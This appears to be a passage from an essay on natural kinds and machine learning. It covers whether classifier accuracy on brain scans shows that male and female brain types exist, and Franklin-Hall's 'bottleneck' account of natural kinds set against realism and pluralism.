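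Another way to test whether a pattern is an artefact is to intervene on it. Medicine that stopped Buckner's auras would not have changed the forest. Buckner speculates that networks that predict protein shapes may rely on complex patterns spread along the whole molecule. If scientists could make a protein fold differently by changing such a pattern, the pattern would be hard to dismiss as an artefact. He doesn't require every real pattern to pass this test, since some sciences can't intervene on what they study.

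Whether something counts as an artefact can also depend on the investigator's purpose. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares to suggest a bright future. Someone studying the film's style needs to explain the flares, but they get in the way of someone measuring the lights on the set. The investigator's purpose affects which features are worth keeping, but it doesn't change their cause, which here was the lens or later editing.

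### Classifying male and female brains

Neuroscientists disagree about whether human brains come in a male and a female type, and both sides appeal to the performance of classifiers. According to Mind Hacks' *no male and female brain types* (2017), Daphna Joel and colleagues proposed in 2015 that for there to be two types, the sexes would have to overlap little in particular brain features, and each brain would have to have only "male" or only "female" features. They concluded from brain scans that human brains don't meet these conditions and are usually mosaics of both kinds of feature. In later analyses, classifiers nevertheless predicted people's sex from such scans with 69 to 77 per cent accuracy in one case and 93 per cent in another.

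These findings don't contradict each other. Suppose men and women differ slightly in each of $n$ independent brain features, by $\delta$ standard deviations on average, and each feature follows the same bell curve within each sex. A classifier that adds up the features will guess correctly with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its average. If $\delta$ is 0.3, one feature gives an accuracy of 56 per cent, and 100 features give 93 per cent. Yet a typical man would be on the male side of the midpoint for only about 56 of the 100 features. Sex would account for about 2 per cent of the variation in any one of them. Real brain features aren't independent, but the example shows how high accuracy and mosaic brains can go together. According to Scientific American, Joel accepts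 that one can guess a person's sex from enough features of their brain, but says that one can't predict the features of a person's brain from their sex.

*Natural Kinds and Machine Learning* (Ward 2026) argues that both sides make implausible assumptions about what a kind is. Requiring every brain to be consistently male or female seems too strict on a cluster account like Boyd's, in which the members of a kind needn't share all its typical properties. But a classifier's accuracy is too weak a test of whether a category is a natural kind. Ward concludes that male and female brains aren't natural kinds, and warns against confusing supervised classification with scientific classification.

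In supervised learning, people choose the categories in advance and the program looks for any difference that separates them. A classifier trained to tell which hospital a brain scan came from could be very accurate if the hospitals used different machines, but nobody would conclude that there were two kinds of brain. *Because the machine can discriminate* describes how researchers who saw male and female brains as distinct categories adopted machine learning, a method that also sorts things into distinct categories. Ward thinks some unsupervised methods might help to identify kinds if researchers use them cautiously, presumably because people don't choose the groups in advance.

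A classifier's accuracy can also come from head size rather than the organisation of the brain, because men's heads are larger on average. Researchers use various statistical methods to correct for this. According to the University of Melbourne, Carla Sanchis-Segura and colleagues compared these methods with direct comparisons of men and women who had similar-sized heads, and found that the choice of method greatly affected how many sex differences appeared, how large they were, and even which sex had the higher value. Accuracy may also not carry over to new people. Lockhart, Fuentes and colleagues (2025), in *Not so binary or generalizable*, make this criticism of a widely publicised study by Ryali and colleagues, whose network misclassified the sex of 18 per cent of participants outside the original sample. They say this error rate is about average for such studies over the past 12 years.

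According to an opinion column by Stock (2024), the researchers also reported that the brain differences predicted how people performed on cognitive tasks. This claim matters more for whether there are two kinds. If other teams confirmed it, the classifier would have found differences that correlate with something other than the labels. Researchers would still have to show that enough other properties cluster in the same way, and explain why they do.

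Someone can accept that there are two sexes and still deny that there are two kinds of brain. In *Sex, Gender, and Essence*, the philosopher John Dupré treats how far generalisations about males or females extend as an empirical question, even within one species. A division that supports many generalisations about reproductive organs may support few about brains.

### Categories that serve many inquirers

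Researchers can apply Boyd's test once they have chosen which properties to study, but people with other interests might choose differently. Franklin-Hall argues that this raises a problem for realists, who believe that which kinds are natural doesn't depend on us at all. Chemists classify elements by atomic number, the number of protons in the nucleus. The philosopher Robin Hendry suggests that if early chemists had cared more about reaction speeds, they might have used atomic weight as well. People who cared only about how materials behave in a centrifuge might have sorted them by density.

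These inquirers would succeed by their own standards, so success doesn't show that anyone's interests match the world's own kinds. Yet realists rely on scientific categories to find out what those kinds are. Franklin-Hall says that unless realists can explain why scientists' interests match those kinds, they have to treat the match as luck.

She also rejects the opposite view, that a category is natural if it serves whatever purposes we have. On that view, three particular ceiling fans and a geranium would be a natural kind if people's only aim were to pick them out. She holds instead that a natural kind corresponds to a category that would serve both actual inquirers and most "neighbouring" ones, whose mental abilities and aims in explaining and predicting differ somewhat from ours. She calls such categories bottlenecks because many different purposes lead to the same category.

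Two facts about the world make bottlenecks possible. First, properties come in clusters, so an inquirer interested in cats' teeth and another interested in their hunting will often arrive at the same group. Second, some things help to explain many others. Neurons, for example, help to explain the behaviour of animals as different as snails and seals, so inquirers with different questions about behaviour will all need the category. Constellations are not bottlenecks, because sailors could have divided the stars differently and navigated just as well.

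This is a middle position in one respect, because a kind can stay the same when our interests change. People can also be wrong about whether a category would serve a given range of inquirers, since that is a fact about the world. Doctors once believed that childlessness caused a range of symptoms in women, which they called hysteria. Childlessness doesn't cause those symptoms, so the category was a mistake even by the doctors' own standards.

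But Franklin-Hall reasonably describes the view as anti-realist. She holds that our values make it correct to define natural kinds in this way, and that we decide how different an inquirer can be and still count as a neighbour. It can be an objective fact that a category serves inquirers within a certain range, even though we choose the range. Similarly, chocolate is poisonous to dogs whatever anyone thinks, but calling something poisonous means little unless we say to whom.

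The view also starts from a list of properties that it doesn't try to justify. Franklin-Hall assumes, for the sake of argument, that the world determines which properties count, so that inquirers use "green" and not "grue". For a network, which properties to start from is part of the question. Bottlenecks can therefore help to choose between ways of grouping things by those properties, but can't justify the properties.

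A realist can reply that some categories succeed in ways that nobody planned. Li gives the example of Mendeleev, who left gaps in the periodic table for unknown elements and correctly predicted some of their properties. In *Natural Kinds*, Khalidi (2023) argues that the success of science is a reason to think its categories are real. He adds that categories can serve our interests and still be real, if our interest is in describing the world accurately.

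Mendeleev's success is strong evidence that his groups reflected something real about the elements. Franklin-Hall can accept this, because her view relies on real causes and real clusters of properties, and denies only that there is a further fact in the world about which clusters are *the* natural kinds. Her view differs from realism over a division in nature that almost no inquirer could use, perhaps because it affects only particles at energies nobody can reach. A realist could still call the two sides different natural kinds, but on Franklin-Hall's view they would not be natural kinds unless neighbouring inquirers had a use for them.

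Unlike both views, Dupré's pluralism allows many classifications of the same things to be equally valid. Ecologists, for example, divide animals into predators and prey, while evolutionary biologists divide them by ancestry. A pluralist can still be a realist, since Plato too could allow more than one correct way to divide a kind. The category "predator" might fail Franklin-Hall's test if too few neighbouring inquirers needed it, but a pluralist would have no reason to consider it less valid.

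Researchers could apply part of Franklin-Hall's test to networks by training them for different tasks and checking which groupings remain useful. Grouping Othello boards by their legal next moves would probably do badly. A pluralist could answer that this grouping is good for predicting the next move, and that it does badly only because the researchers are testing it on other tasks.
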